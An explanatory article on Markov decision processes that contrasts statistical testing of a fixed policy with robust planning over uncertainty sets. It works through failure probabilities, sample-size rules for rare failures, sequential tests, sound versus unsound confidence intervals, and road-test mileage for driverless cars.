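# Testing a fixed policy and planning a robust policy in Markov decision processes

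## Markov decision processes, policies and sources of error

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where what happens next depends partly on chance. Operations research, artificial intelligence and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems) all use MDPs. Policy testing uses samples to decide whether a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, performs well enough or fails rarely enough. Robust planning computes the policy with the best worst-case result over a range of models that might be true.

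### States, actions, policies and values

At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to s′ after action a in state s, for every s, a and s′. The true kernel is the one that governs the real system. The Markov assumption, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists among the basics, is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If a machine breaks down more often as it ages, its age must therefore be part of the state.

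A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. One could also let the choice depend on everything that has happened so far, but Grand-Clément proves that in an ordinary discounted MDP this gains nothing: some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does as well as any other. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put it in their survey, the policy and the MDP together induce a Markov chain, a process that simply moves from state to state. Its transition matrix L has the entries

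L(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that it earns. From a starting state s it is

v(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ],

where E averages over all the runs that the policy and the kernel can produce, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 the value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, since it sets the time scale over which rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward has lost half its weight after about 69.

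*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes two real-world meanings of the discount factor γ. Later rewards may actually be worth less, or something outside the agent's control may end the process with probability 1 − γ at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the second interpretation to work from 1970 and cautions that the discounted sum of rewards equals the undiscounted sum up to the random end only in expectation. This interpretation also fits badly when the probability of ending depends on the state or action.

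The infinite sum needs no infinite calculation. A policy's value in one state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which gives one linear equation per state. In matrix form, with r now the vector of expected one-step rewards under the policy,

v = r + γLv, and therefore v = (I − γL)⁻¹ r.

A small example from Grand-Clément illustrates the system. From a start state s₀, the agent moves to a good state G, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state B, which gives no reward. Both lead back to s₀. If the policy reaches G with probability q, then v(G) = 1 + γv(s₀), v(B) = γv(s₀), and v(s₀) = γ[q v(G) + (1 − q) v(B)]. Solving these equations gives v(s₀) = γq/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, v(s₀) is about 3.8 for q = 0.8 and about 0.95 for q = 0.2.

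Inverting the matrix becomes expensive when there are many states. An alternative is to start from any guess and apply the right-hand side of the equation again and again; each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Planning with a known kernel works in nearly the same way, except that each pass takes the best action in every state instead of the policy's own:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], with the sum over s′.

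All of this assumes that the transition kernel is known. Suilen and colleagues describe this requirement as often prohibitive in practice, because most applications require estimating the probabilities from data.

### Failure as a kind of value

We often want to know how likely a policy is to end in disaster, regardless of its average reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) uses the example of a chemical plant that explodes when temperature or pressure passes a limit. If the explosion carries a large negative reward, the best policy will generally avoid it, but the engineer still does not know how likely an explosion is. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore define risk separately from reward, as the probability that a run of the policy enters an error state.

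Their construction turns this probability into a value. They add an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves, and send the agent there after any error state. That move costs 1, every other move costs 0, and the discount factor is 1. A run's total cost is then 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise, so the average total cost is the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gets the same result by counting unsafe states and ending the run at the first one.

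A hypothetical machine breaks at each step with probability 0.001, finishes its job with probability 0.099 and carries on with probability 0.9. The probability f that it breaks before finishing the job satisfies f = 0.001 + 0.9f, so f = 0.01.

For the expected total cost to equal the probability of entering an unsafe region, each run must incur the cost at most once. If the process continues after entering the region and incurs a cost of 1 at every step there, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. That number is 0.1 both when 1 percent of runs have ten unsafe steps and when 10 percent have one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this point for robots: a limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe set, but the two are not equivalent. The expected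 number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so capping the number also caps the probability, though it rules out some policies that fail rarely enough.

The other detail is the discount, which makes a failure at step t add only γᵗ to the total when γ is below 1. For the machine, γ = 0.9 turns the equation into f = 0.001 + 0.81f, which gives about 0.0053, roughly half the true rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that the discounted total is a weighted average of the probabilities of having failed by step 0, by step 1, by step 2 and so on, with weights that fall geometrically. It can never exceed the true failure probability and may be far below it when failures come late. A discounted cost below the threshold therefore doesn't prove that the failure probability is below it too.

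Without a discount, the equation for a harmless state that the agent never leaves is f = f, which any number satisfies. So before solving for the other states, one has to use the graph of possible transitions to find all the states from which failure cannot be reached, and set their values to 0.

### Chance, ignorance and sampling error

Even a machine whose transition probabilities are known exactly may break in one job out of a hundred. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which a different policy or machine can change but more data cannot. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the kernel. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a player who wants heads and can choose among several coins. A player who knows each coin's bias knows which one to pick, though the toss may still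 land tails. Without that knowledge, the player is also unsure which coin to pick and how likely heads is. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that work on MDPs also calls aleatoric uncertainty "internal" and epistemic uncertainty "parametric".

Not knowing the kernel exactly can matter a great deal when the event is rare. If the machine actually breaks with probability 0.002 per step and finishes with probability 0.098, its failure probability is 0.02, twice the earlier figure. An engineer would need to observe a great many steps to tell 0.001 from 0.002. Robust planning handles this problem with an uncertainty set, the set of kernels that the planner treats as possible. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general framework, in which the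 unknown transition probabilities are random variables and a risk measure scores the policy's random return.

Sampling error is the difference between an estimate from a finite sample and the true value. In 100 jobs, the machine with a failure probability of 0.01 has a 37 percent chance of not breaking once. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses. Its bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but this isn't certain because the tosses may have been a fluke.

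Sampling error and ignorance of the kernel are different sources of error, although more data from the real world reduces both. An analyst may know every transition probability of a system that is too large to solve, and simulate it instead. Kueffner and colleagues describe this as the usual motive for sampling from Markov chains. The resulting estimate has sampling error even though the transition probabilities are known. Conversely, if a simulator uses the wrong probabilities, a hundred million runs will give the failure rate inside the simulator almost exactly but leave the real-world rate as uncertain as before. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) says that the model of disturbances behind such estimates can come from expert knowledge or from data. Errors in that knowledge or data carry over to the estimate.

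### The failure probability and the error level

A test of a policy can also fail, by giving the wrong verdict. In *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026) require a testing procedure to stop with probability 1 and to give a wrong verdict with probability at most δ, whichever admissible kernel is the true one. The error level δ bounds a probability over the samples the procedure draws, whereas the policy's failure probability is over runs of the policy.

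Collecting more data can reduce a test's error probability δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, but it doesn't change how often the machine breaks. δ and the policy's failure probability can also differ greatly in size. Given enough runs, a test with δ = 0.05 may support the conclusion that a policy fails less than once in a million runs, while a test with a δ of one in a million may support only the conclusion that it fails less than half the time.

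Mestres and colleagues write δ for the tolerated failure probability, so the policy must stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They put a bar over the δ when they bound the chance of misleading samples. Readers who move between their work and that of Ariu and colleagues need to check which probability δ stands for.

The error level δ must also hold for the whole procedure, including the rule for when to stop. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities compute an interval, collect more data if it is too wide, and repeat, allowing an error probability of δ each time. Each interval taken alone is wrong with probability at most δ, but the final one may exceed that level because the procedure stops when the data look favourable. They compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right".

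### Forms of access to the world

How much a tester can learn depends on how the data arrive. The taxonomies in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen et al. and Kueffner et al. use different terms but largely overlap.

| Access | What the tester can do | Unit of data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kernel | Solve the equations for the value | None | Cost of computing with many states |
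| Generative model | Pick any state and action and draw the next state | One transition | Few real systems can start anywhere |
| Local simulator | Go back to any state already visited and continue from there | One run, whole or partial | States not yet visited stay out of reach |
| Rollouts | Start at the beginning and run a policy to the end | One run | Rarely visited states yield little data |
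| Logged data | Read a fixed record of past transitions | One transition | The record may lack the states that matter |

A generative model can serve as a local simulator, and a local simulator can produce rollouts, but not the other way round. A rollout of H steps takes H draws from a generative model, so sample counts under different forms of access are not directly comparable. Logged data pose a further problem when a different policy produced them, because they concentrate on the states that policy visited. One can still compute bounds from a fixed record that are correct with a stated probability, as Kueffner and colleagues remark, but the bounds may be too far apart to be useful.

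The word "simulator" means that a tester can start or restart the process at will, and it usually also means a computer program. If it is a program, the draws come from the program's kernel, and the tester still doesn't know how well that kernel matches the true one, however much access the program allows.

Besides the form of access, a test depends on what the tester knows about which transitions are possible. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that heads ever comes up is 1 if the coin has any chance of heads, however small, and 0 if it has none, and a tester cannot distinguish these cases from any finite run of tails. For the probability of ever reaching a state, Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume either a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on the smallest non-zero probability. Without one of these, no finite sample can support a guarantee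 in general. This problem does not arise for discounted values or for the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, because a transition with a tiny probability can change them only by a tiny amount.

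## The two problems stated side by side

In both policy testing and robust planning, v(π, P) denotes the value of policy π under kernel P from a fixed starting state, and κ denotes the value that a policy must reach. If the value is a failure probability, lower is better, so it must be at most κ, and the worst case is the maximum.

### Policy testing

The tester receives a policy π, a threshold κ, an error level δ and samples from the true kernel, and must return one of two verdicts: the value is above κ, or it is below κ. The procedure has to satisfy, for every admissible kernel P,

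Pr_P[ wrong verdict ] ≤ δ,

where the subscript means that the samples come from P. The words "for every" matter here. A procedure that ignores the data and always answers "above" is never wrong when the value really is above κ, but it is always wrong under other kernels. The tester must settle how to sample, when to stop and how to turn data into a verdict without knowing P. One procedure therefore has to serve for all kernels, although the right verdict differs from one kernel to another.

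Ariu and colleagues exclude kernels under which the value equals κ. Kernels whose values are just above and just below κ produce almost the same data, so the number of samples needed for a reliable verdict grows without limit as the value approaches κ. They also assume that κ lies between the lowest and highest values the policy could have under any kernel, since otherwise the tester would know the answer without data.

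*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys an older form of the test, which runs a system many times to decide whether the probability of an event is at least a given threshold. This form handles borderline cases with an indifference region, a band around the threshold in which either verdict is acceptable. If the limit on the failure probability is 0.003, a band from 0.002 to 0.004 lets a policy with a failure rate of 0.0035 pass. A tester who can't accept that could put the whole band below the limit, say from 0.002 to 0.003, but the test would then sometimes fail a policy that is good enough. The older form also has separate error levels for passing a dangerous policy and failing a safe one, which is useful if the first mistake is much worse.

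The policy has to be fixed. Legay and Delahaye warn that their method doesn't work for models that leave some choices open, because the sample frequencies then depend on how the simulator happens to make those choices. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes a way to check whether any policy meets a threshold by picking many policies at random and testing each one. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests, so to keep it at α over M tests, each test must have an error level of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M). With 100 policies and α = 0.05, that is about 0.0005 per test. If no tested policy passes, an untested one may still meet the threshold.

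### Robust planning

The planner receives an uncertainty set U and returns a policy that attains

max over π of [ min over P in U of v(π, P) ].

The best robust value may still be too low to be acceptable. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) study the threshold version of the problem, which is to decide, given U and κ, whether some policy π has a robust value of at least κ, meaning that v(π, P) ≥ κ for every P in U. Like a test, this version has a yes-or-no answer.

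Neither version involves samples or δ. Any data are used beforehand, to choose the set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a history of observations to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. Their policy does at least as well as its worst case with confidence at least 1 − β. An engineer can also choose the set from experience, but then the result has no stated probability of being right.

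Suilen and colleagues describe robust planning as a game between the agent and "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities. In the formula above, nature picks one kernel and keeps it. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also consider a version in which nature may pick a new kernel from the set at every step. This extra freedom cannot improve the agent's worst case, and they prove that it leaves the worst case unchanged for discounted costs over an infinite horizon when the set is rectangular, meaning that nature can choose separately for each state and action. A policy test has no such version because it assumes that one kernel produces all the samples. If that kernel later changes, the test's result may no longer hold.

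### The order of the quantifiers

Both problems have the form "there is something that works for every kernel":

- **Testing:** there is a procedure such that, for every admissible kernel P, its verdict about P is wrong with probability at most δ.
- **Robust planning, threshold version:** there is a policy such that, for every kernel P in U, its value under P is at least κ.

In testing, "for every kernel" applies to the reliability of the procedure. A test can be good even if the policy is terrible under most kernels, as long as the test usually fails the policy when one of those kernels is the true one. The verdict is about only the true kernel. The robust guarantee covers the policy's performance under all the kernels in U at once, including those that are not the true one.

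Swapping the order of "there is a policy" and "for every kernel" changes the robust problem. Take the earlier example with a good state G and a bad state B, and give the agent two actions in the start state. Grand-Clément considers a set of two kernels. Under one, action 1 always leads to G and action 2 to B; under the other, the outcomes are reversed. For each kernel there is a policy that always reaches G, with a value of about 4.7 at γ = 0.9. But the planner must commit to a policy without knowing which kernel is true. The best memoryless policy picks an action by tossing a fair coin each time, and its value is about 2.4 under either kernel.

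A policy with memory can do better. It tosses the coin once, sees whether it has reached G, and from then on takes the action that leads there. Its value is about 4.3 under both kernels. Memory helps here because the first step reveals which kernel is true, so the policy in effect contains a small test. In an ordinary discounted MDP, memory gives no advantage.

The smallest rectangular set that contains both kernels also contains a kernel under which both actions lead to B. No policy earns anything under that kernel, so the answer is 0 whether the policy or the kernel is chosen first. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the order of choice never changes the result for their rectangular sets.

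### Neighbouring problems

Several related problems share parts of these two statements.

| Problem | Given | Returned | Kernel in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy testing | A policy, κ, δ and samples | A verdict: above or below κ | The true one |
| Policy evaluation | A policy, with a known kernel or samples | The policy's value, exact or estimated | The known one or the true one |
| Best policy identification | δ and samples | The best policy | The true one |
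| Robust policy evaluation | A policy and a set U | The policy's lowest value over U | Every one in U |
| Robust planning | A set U | The policy with the highest robust value | Every one in U |
| Robust planning, threshold version | A set U and κ | Yes or no | Every one in U |

The term "policy evaluation" has at least three meanings in this literature. Suilen and colleagues use it for computing a policy's value when the kernel is known. Ariu and colleagues use it for estimating that value from samples to within ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Grand-Clément uses it for finding the policy's worst-case value over an uncertainty set, which Suilen and Pérez call robust policy evaluation.

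Testing can be much easier than estimating. If a policy crashes in 30 of its first 100 runs, it clearly fails a limit of 0.003, even though its true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.4. Testing is harder than estimating when the value is close to the threshold κ. An estimate accurate to within ε may then not show whether the policy passes, because the possible values lie on both sides of κ.

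Best policy identification has the same "for every kernel" condition as testing. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) requires the procedure to return the optimal policy of the true MDP with an error probability of at most δ, for any MDP in the class. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) allows for ties by counting any optimal policy as correct. Being optimal does not imply meeting the threshold κ, or vice versa. Ariu and colleagues nevertheless turn a method for best policy identification into a test by comparing the policy in question with a second one whose value is exactly the threshold.

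### An example with two routes

A hypothetical vehicle can take a short route or a long route to its destination, and each route counts as a policy. The vehicle's operator requires a crash rate of at most 0.003 per trip. The operator's best single estimates of the crash rates, called the nominal rates, are 0.001 for the short route and 0.0015 for the long one. Few vehicles have driven the short route, so the operator considers any rate from 0.0005 to 0.01 possible. The long route is more familiar, so its range is narrower, from 0.001 to 0.002.

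Nominal planning treats the best estimates as true and picks the short route. Robust planning compares the worst cases, 0.01 for the short route and 0.002 for the long one, and picks the long route. The answer to the threshold question is yes, because the long route, unlike the short one, stays below 0.003 throughout its range.

Suppose the operator now tests both routes, using enough real trips for the chosen δ. The verdicts depend on the true rates, which may lie outside the ranges.

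| Route | True crash rate | Worst case in the set | Accepted on its worst case? | Correct test verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.001 | 0.01 | No | Pass |
| Short | 0.008 | 0.01 | No | Fail |
| Long | 0.0015 | 0.002 | Yes | Pass |
| Long | 0.005 | 0.002 | Yes | Fail |

All four combinations can occur, so neither answer implies the other. If the short route's true rate is 0.001, it will probably pass the test even though robust planning rejects it. The two results are consistent because the operator's set still allowed a rate of 0.01, and the test used data that the set did not reflect. If the long route's true rate is 0.005, it will probably fail the test even though robust planning chose it. The planner's calculation was correct, but the set for the long route did not include 0.005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui promise robustness only to changes "within given sets".

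If the set contains the true kernel, one of the two implications holds: a policy whose worst case meets the requirement also meets it in reality, and a test will pass it with probability at least 1 − δ. The converse fails even then, because robust planning rejects the short route although its true rate of 0.001 lies well inside its range. A bound can also be correct when the true rate is outside the range. If the long route's true rate were 0.0008, for example, the bound of 0.002 would still be correct.

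If both routes pass the test, the operator still doesn't know which one is safer. Robust planning always ranks them, but the route it picks may still exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.001, for example, it would pick the long route even though that route's worst case is twice the limit. The threshold version is therefore worth stating separately.

A test result can change the set the planner uses. If the short route passes, the operator can narrow the range for its rate to between 0.0005 and 0.003, accepting that the result may be wrong. Robust planning still selects the long route, whose worst-case rate is 0.002. If the long route then fails its test, the operator should conclude that its rate is above 0.003 and switch to the short route. The chance that at least one of the two results is wrong may be as high as 2δ.

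A method can also be designed to plan a policy and then check it. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) considers environments drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The method computes a robust policy from a training set of environments, then evaluates that fixed policy on a separate verification set. This evaluation gives a performance level and a bound on the risk that the policy falls short of it in a new environment. Using a separate set is important because a policy tends to look better than it is on the data used to select it.

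### Testing as robust planning with one policy

One could object that a test is robust planning with a single policy to choose from. The maximum over policies then drops out, and the planner only has to compute the worst case for that policy and compare it with κ. This gives a yes or no answer about a fixed policy, as a test does.

But this calculation is robust policy evaluation, and its result depends only on the policy and the set. For the short route the result is 0.01, whether the true rate is 0.001 or 0.008. The operator could compute it without making any trips, and making trips would change it only if the operator also revised the set. The result of a test instead depends on samples from the true kernel, and a tester who counts crashes doesn't need a range of possible rates.

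The objection is stronger if the set comes from samples of the true system. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, show that if such a set contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value with at least the same probability. So if the worst crash rate in the set is below 0.003, the operator can pass the route with an error probability of at most δ. As in a test, this is a conclusion about the true kernel. It depends on how the operator built the set, since the same calculation on a guessed set would not justify it.

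Even then, the worst case alone can only show that a policy passes. Suppose the data for the short route give a range from 0.0005 to 0.01. The worst case is above the limit of 0.003, but this doesn't show that the route is too dangerous, since most of the data may point to a much lower rate. The operator can fail the route only if the best case in the set is also above the limit. When the limit lies inside the range, the operator has to collect more data and try again, with an error level that covers all the attempts together. Adding a best-case calculation and a valid stopping rule turns robust policy evaluation into a test, and the stopping rule of Ariu and colleagues contains a worst-case calculation of this kind.

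Fixing the policy doesn't always make the robust problem easy. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), robust policy evaluation is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets that are not rectangular, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Suilen and Pérez prove that a fixed policy's worst case can be computed in polynomial time when the set is rectangular by state and action and described by linear inequalities. For such sets, one can therefore check a proposed policy against κ efficiently, though finding a policy that meets κ may be harder. A test that counts failures avoids this calculation. Legay and Delahaye note that its running time doesn't depend on the number of states, but the number of runs grows as the tester demands smaller errors or a narrower indifference region.

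## How many trials it takes to bound a rare failure

A tester who only records whether each rollout ends in failure can ignore states, actions and kernels. If the policy is fixed and every run starts afresh in the same way, each run fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The number of runs n and the number of failures x then contain all the evidence about p. Below, c is the highest failure probability that the operator accepts, written κ in the previous section.

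### Runs without a failure

The simplest test passes the policy only if all n runs are free of failures. A policy with failure probability p gets through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is c or more, that is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, so the chance of passing a policy that is too dangerous stays within δ as long as

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − c).

For the vehicle operator's limit of 0.003 crashes per trip and δ = 0.05, this gives 998 trips. When c is small, −ln(1 − c) is almost exactly c, and ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/c clean runs. Equivalently, after n clean runs the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of trips only from 998 to 2,300, whereas making the limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many trips.

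Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, built this rule into a software testing tool and tried it on trained policies. In one task, an agent must cross slippery ice within 100 steps, with a tolerated failure probability of 0.001. The tool calculated that it needed 2,995 runs. The policy's failure rate, estimated from 100,000 runs, was about 0.002, and the test found a failure in 99 of 100 repetitions. They also treat a single failure as proof that the policy breaks the requirement. This is too strong, because a policy that fails at half the permitted rate has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs.

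### Allowing some failures

The vehicle operator has the same problem. If the short route's true crash rate is 0.001, a third of the limit, the chance of 998 trips without a crash is 0.999⁹⁹⁸, or about 37 percent. The test's power, which is the probability that a good policy passes, is therefore low.

The operator can improve the test by running more trips and allowing some crashes. For each number of crashes allowed, the operator finds the smallest number of trips n at which a policy whose crash probability is exactly at the limit would pass with probability at most δ.

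| Crashes allowed | Trips needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.001 | At 0.002 | At 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | about 2,100 | 65% | 21% | 5% |
| 4 | about 3,050 | 81% | 27% | 5% |
| 7 | about 4,400 | 92% | 35% | 5% |

All four tests give the same protection against a dangerous policy, and the extra trips only make a safe policy more likely to pass. Even the longest test usually rejects a policy with an acceptable failure rate of 0.002.

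The operator has to pick a row before the trips begin. Suppose the operator plans on 998 clean trips but switches to the test that allows one crash in 1,580 trips if a crash occurs. A policy with a crash rate of 0.003 then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

### An exact bound from any result

The same reasoning turns any count into a bound. After x failures in n runs, the upper bound u is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have a chance of exactly δ:

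Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum over i from 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With seven crashes in 4,400 trips the observed rate is 0.0016 and u is just under 0.003. With no crashes the equation reduces to u = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-failure rule again.

A lower bound follows in the same way from the chance of x or more failures. The two bounds, each computed with half of δ, form the Clopper-Pearson interval. Splitting δ raises the upper end after n clean runs from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives both ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, which standard software can compute. It also turns such an interval into a test, which is inconclusive when the limit lies inside the interval.

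A cruder bound, due to Okamoto and better known in its general form as Hoeffding's inequality, puts the observed rate over n runs within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at δ = 0.05, it needs 18,445 runs, while Budde and colleagues find that Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701. (Christensen and colleagues give a figure of over 70,000 runs, but the formula they quote gives 18,445.) The gap is far wider for rare failures. For a given δ, the Okamoto margin depends only on n, even if no run has failed, so its one-sided version needs about 166,000 trips without a crash to show that the crash rate is below 0.003, while the exact bound needs 998.

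### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the results after every run and can stop early, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs continues even if the first 50 trips all end in a crash. The best-known sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, compares a good crash rate with a bad one, say 0.001 and 0.003. It tracks how many times more probable the results so far are under the bad rate than under the good one. This ratio starts at 1. Each crash triples it, and each clean trip multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, a drop of about 0.2 percent. The operator fails the policy once the ratio reaches 20 and passes it once the ratio falls to 1/20.

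With these settings, the policy passes after 1,495 clean trips in a row, and each crash raises the number of trips required by about 548. Three crashes in the first 150 trips end the test with a fail. Neither error probability exceeds 0.05, because the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 if the good rate is the true one, and the same bound applies to its ever falling to 1/20 if the bad rate is. On average the test takes roughly 3,100 trips at a true rate of 0.001 and 2,400 at 0.003. A fixed-size test with the same two error levels takes about 5,200.

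The saving depends on accepting either verdict when the true rate lies in the indifference region between the two values. Budde and colleagues call the test sound only under that condition. The test also tends to run longest when the true rate is in that region, sometimes beyond 5,200 trips.

### Estimating a rare rate

Showing that p is below c takes a small multiple of 1/c runs. Sometimes the operator wants to know p itself, to within a fixed percentage. The observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this is about 1/√(np) when p is small, and np is the expected number of failures. The relative error therefore depends on how many failures the tester sees, however many runs that takes. For a relative error ρ at 95 percent confidence,

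n ≈ (1.96/ρ)² / p.

Estimating a failure probability p to within 20 percent of its true value, with 95 percent confidence, requires about 96 observed failures. On average, it takes about 96,000 runs to see that many failures if p is 0.001, and about 96 million if p is one in a million.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall, which was more than the agent was trained on. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three took about 510,000 episodes. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by plain simulation, 36 had not fallen by the end, so the comparison could not rank those 36. Methods such as importance sampling, which steer the runs towards failures, can reduce the number of episodes needed.

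### Unsound bounds in common tools

Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its interval contains the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever the true value is. Several textbook methods reach the stated probability only on average over all possible values of p, and they do badly when failures are rare. For example, the usual 95 percent Wald interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. After 100 trips without a crash, the estimated standard error is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. If the true crash rate is 0.003, 100 trips will include no crashes 74 percent of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at least that often.

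Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checking tools they knew of. When the user sets the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities, though three of those five used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. When the user sets the precision and the tool decides when to stop, only two of ten tools used a sound method. Many of the others recomputed an interval after each run and stopped once it was narrow enough. This breaks the guarantee even if each interval is Clopper-Pearson, as with the repeated intervals described earlier.

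They recommend Clopper-Pearson in both settings. If the user sets the precision, the tool should calculate in advance how many runs are enough in the worst case, when half the runs fail. It can also use part of δ for a rough first estimate, then choose the number of remaining runs based on that estimate.

Rare outcomes can mislead in the same way when we estimate a policy's value, where each run returns a sum of rewards instead of a yes or no. In an experiment by Budde and colleagues, all of the expected reward came from an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000. The textbook 95 percent interval from 500 runs contained the true value only 39 percent of the time, because most samples missed the outcome. If the total reward has known limits, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the observed distribution of total rewards can be from the true one. With 1,000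 runs and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on the value is the average after replacing the highest 4.3 percent of the results with the lowest possible reward. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. If the rewards have no upper limit, the method gives only a lower bound.

### Failures that may come at any time

The runs considered so far all end, as a vehicle's trip does. But a requirement that a system never enter an unsafe state may apply to a run with no last step. The tester then faces the earlier problem of the coin that may or may not ever land heads. A system that fails with probability one in a billion at every step is certain to fail eventually, but 998 runs of 1,000 steps each have a 99.9 percent chance of showing no failure.

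When estimating a discounted value, the tester can cut runs short. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the steps after the first 917 together add less than 0.01. For an undiscounted failure probability, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) relies on a lower bound p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities, which is one of the assumptions from the first section.

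This bound helps the tester recognise a trap, a set of states that a run can never leave. Once a run is in a trap with no failure state in it, the tester can count it as safe. Suppose a run keeps circling among a few states. If some state and action there had an exit, its probability would be at least p_min, and the chance of missing it in n tries would be at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. The tester therefore needs

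n ≥ ln(1/δ′) / −ln(1 − p_min)

tries of each state and action in the set, where δ′ is the share of the error level for that check. This is the zero-failure rule with an exit in place of a crash. With p_min = 1/3 and δ′ = 0.1 it takes six tries, and with p_min = 0.001 and δ′ = 0.05 it takes 2,995. The tester must now be able to recognise states and remember them, which simple counting of failures did not require.

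Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm on the harder problem of finding the best probability any policy can achieve, running it for 30 minutes on each of 16 models. Given only p_min, it narrowed the answer to an interval less than 0.1 wide on six models and gave no useful bounds on five. When they also supplied the number of possible next states for each state and action, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16.

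One could instead use p_min to calculate a cut-off after which hardly any run is still undecided. Budde and colleagues show that this works in principle for expected rewards up to reaching a goal, but the cut-off is impractically late. For a chain of five states with p_min = 0.05, their formula gives more than 100 million blocks of five steps per run.

### Miles of driverless driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies these formulas to road tests of driverless cars, where failures are very rare. It calculates how many miles the cars would need to drive to show that they match human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the results are for 95 percent confidence.

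| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is at most the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is below the human one if it is in fact 20 percent lower, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

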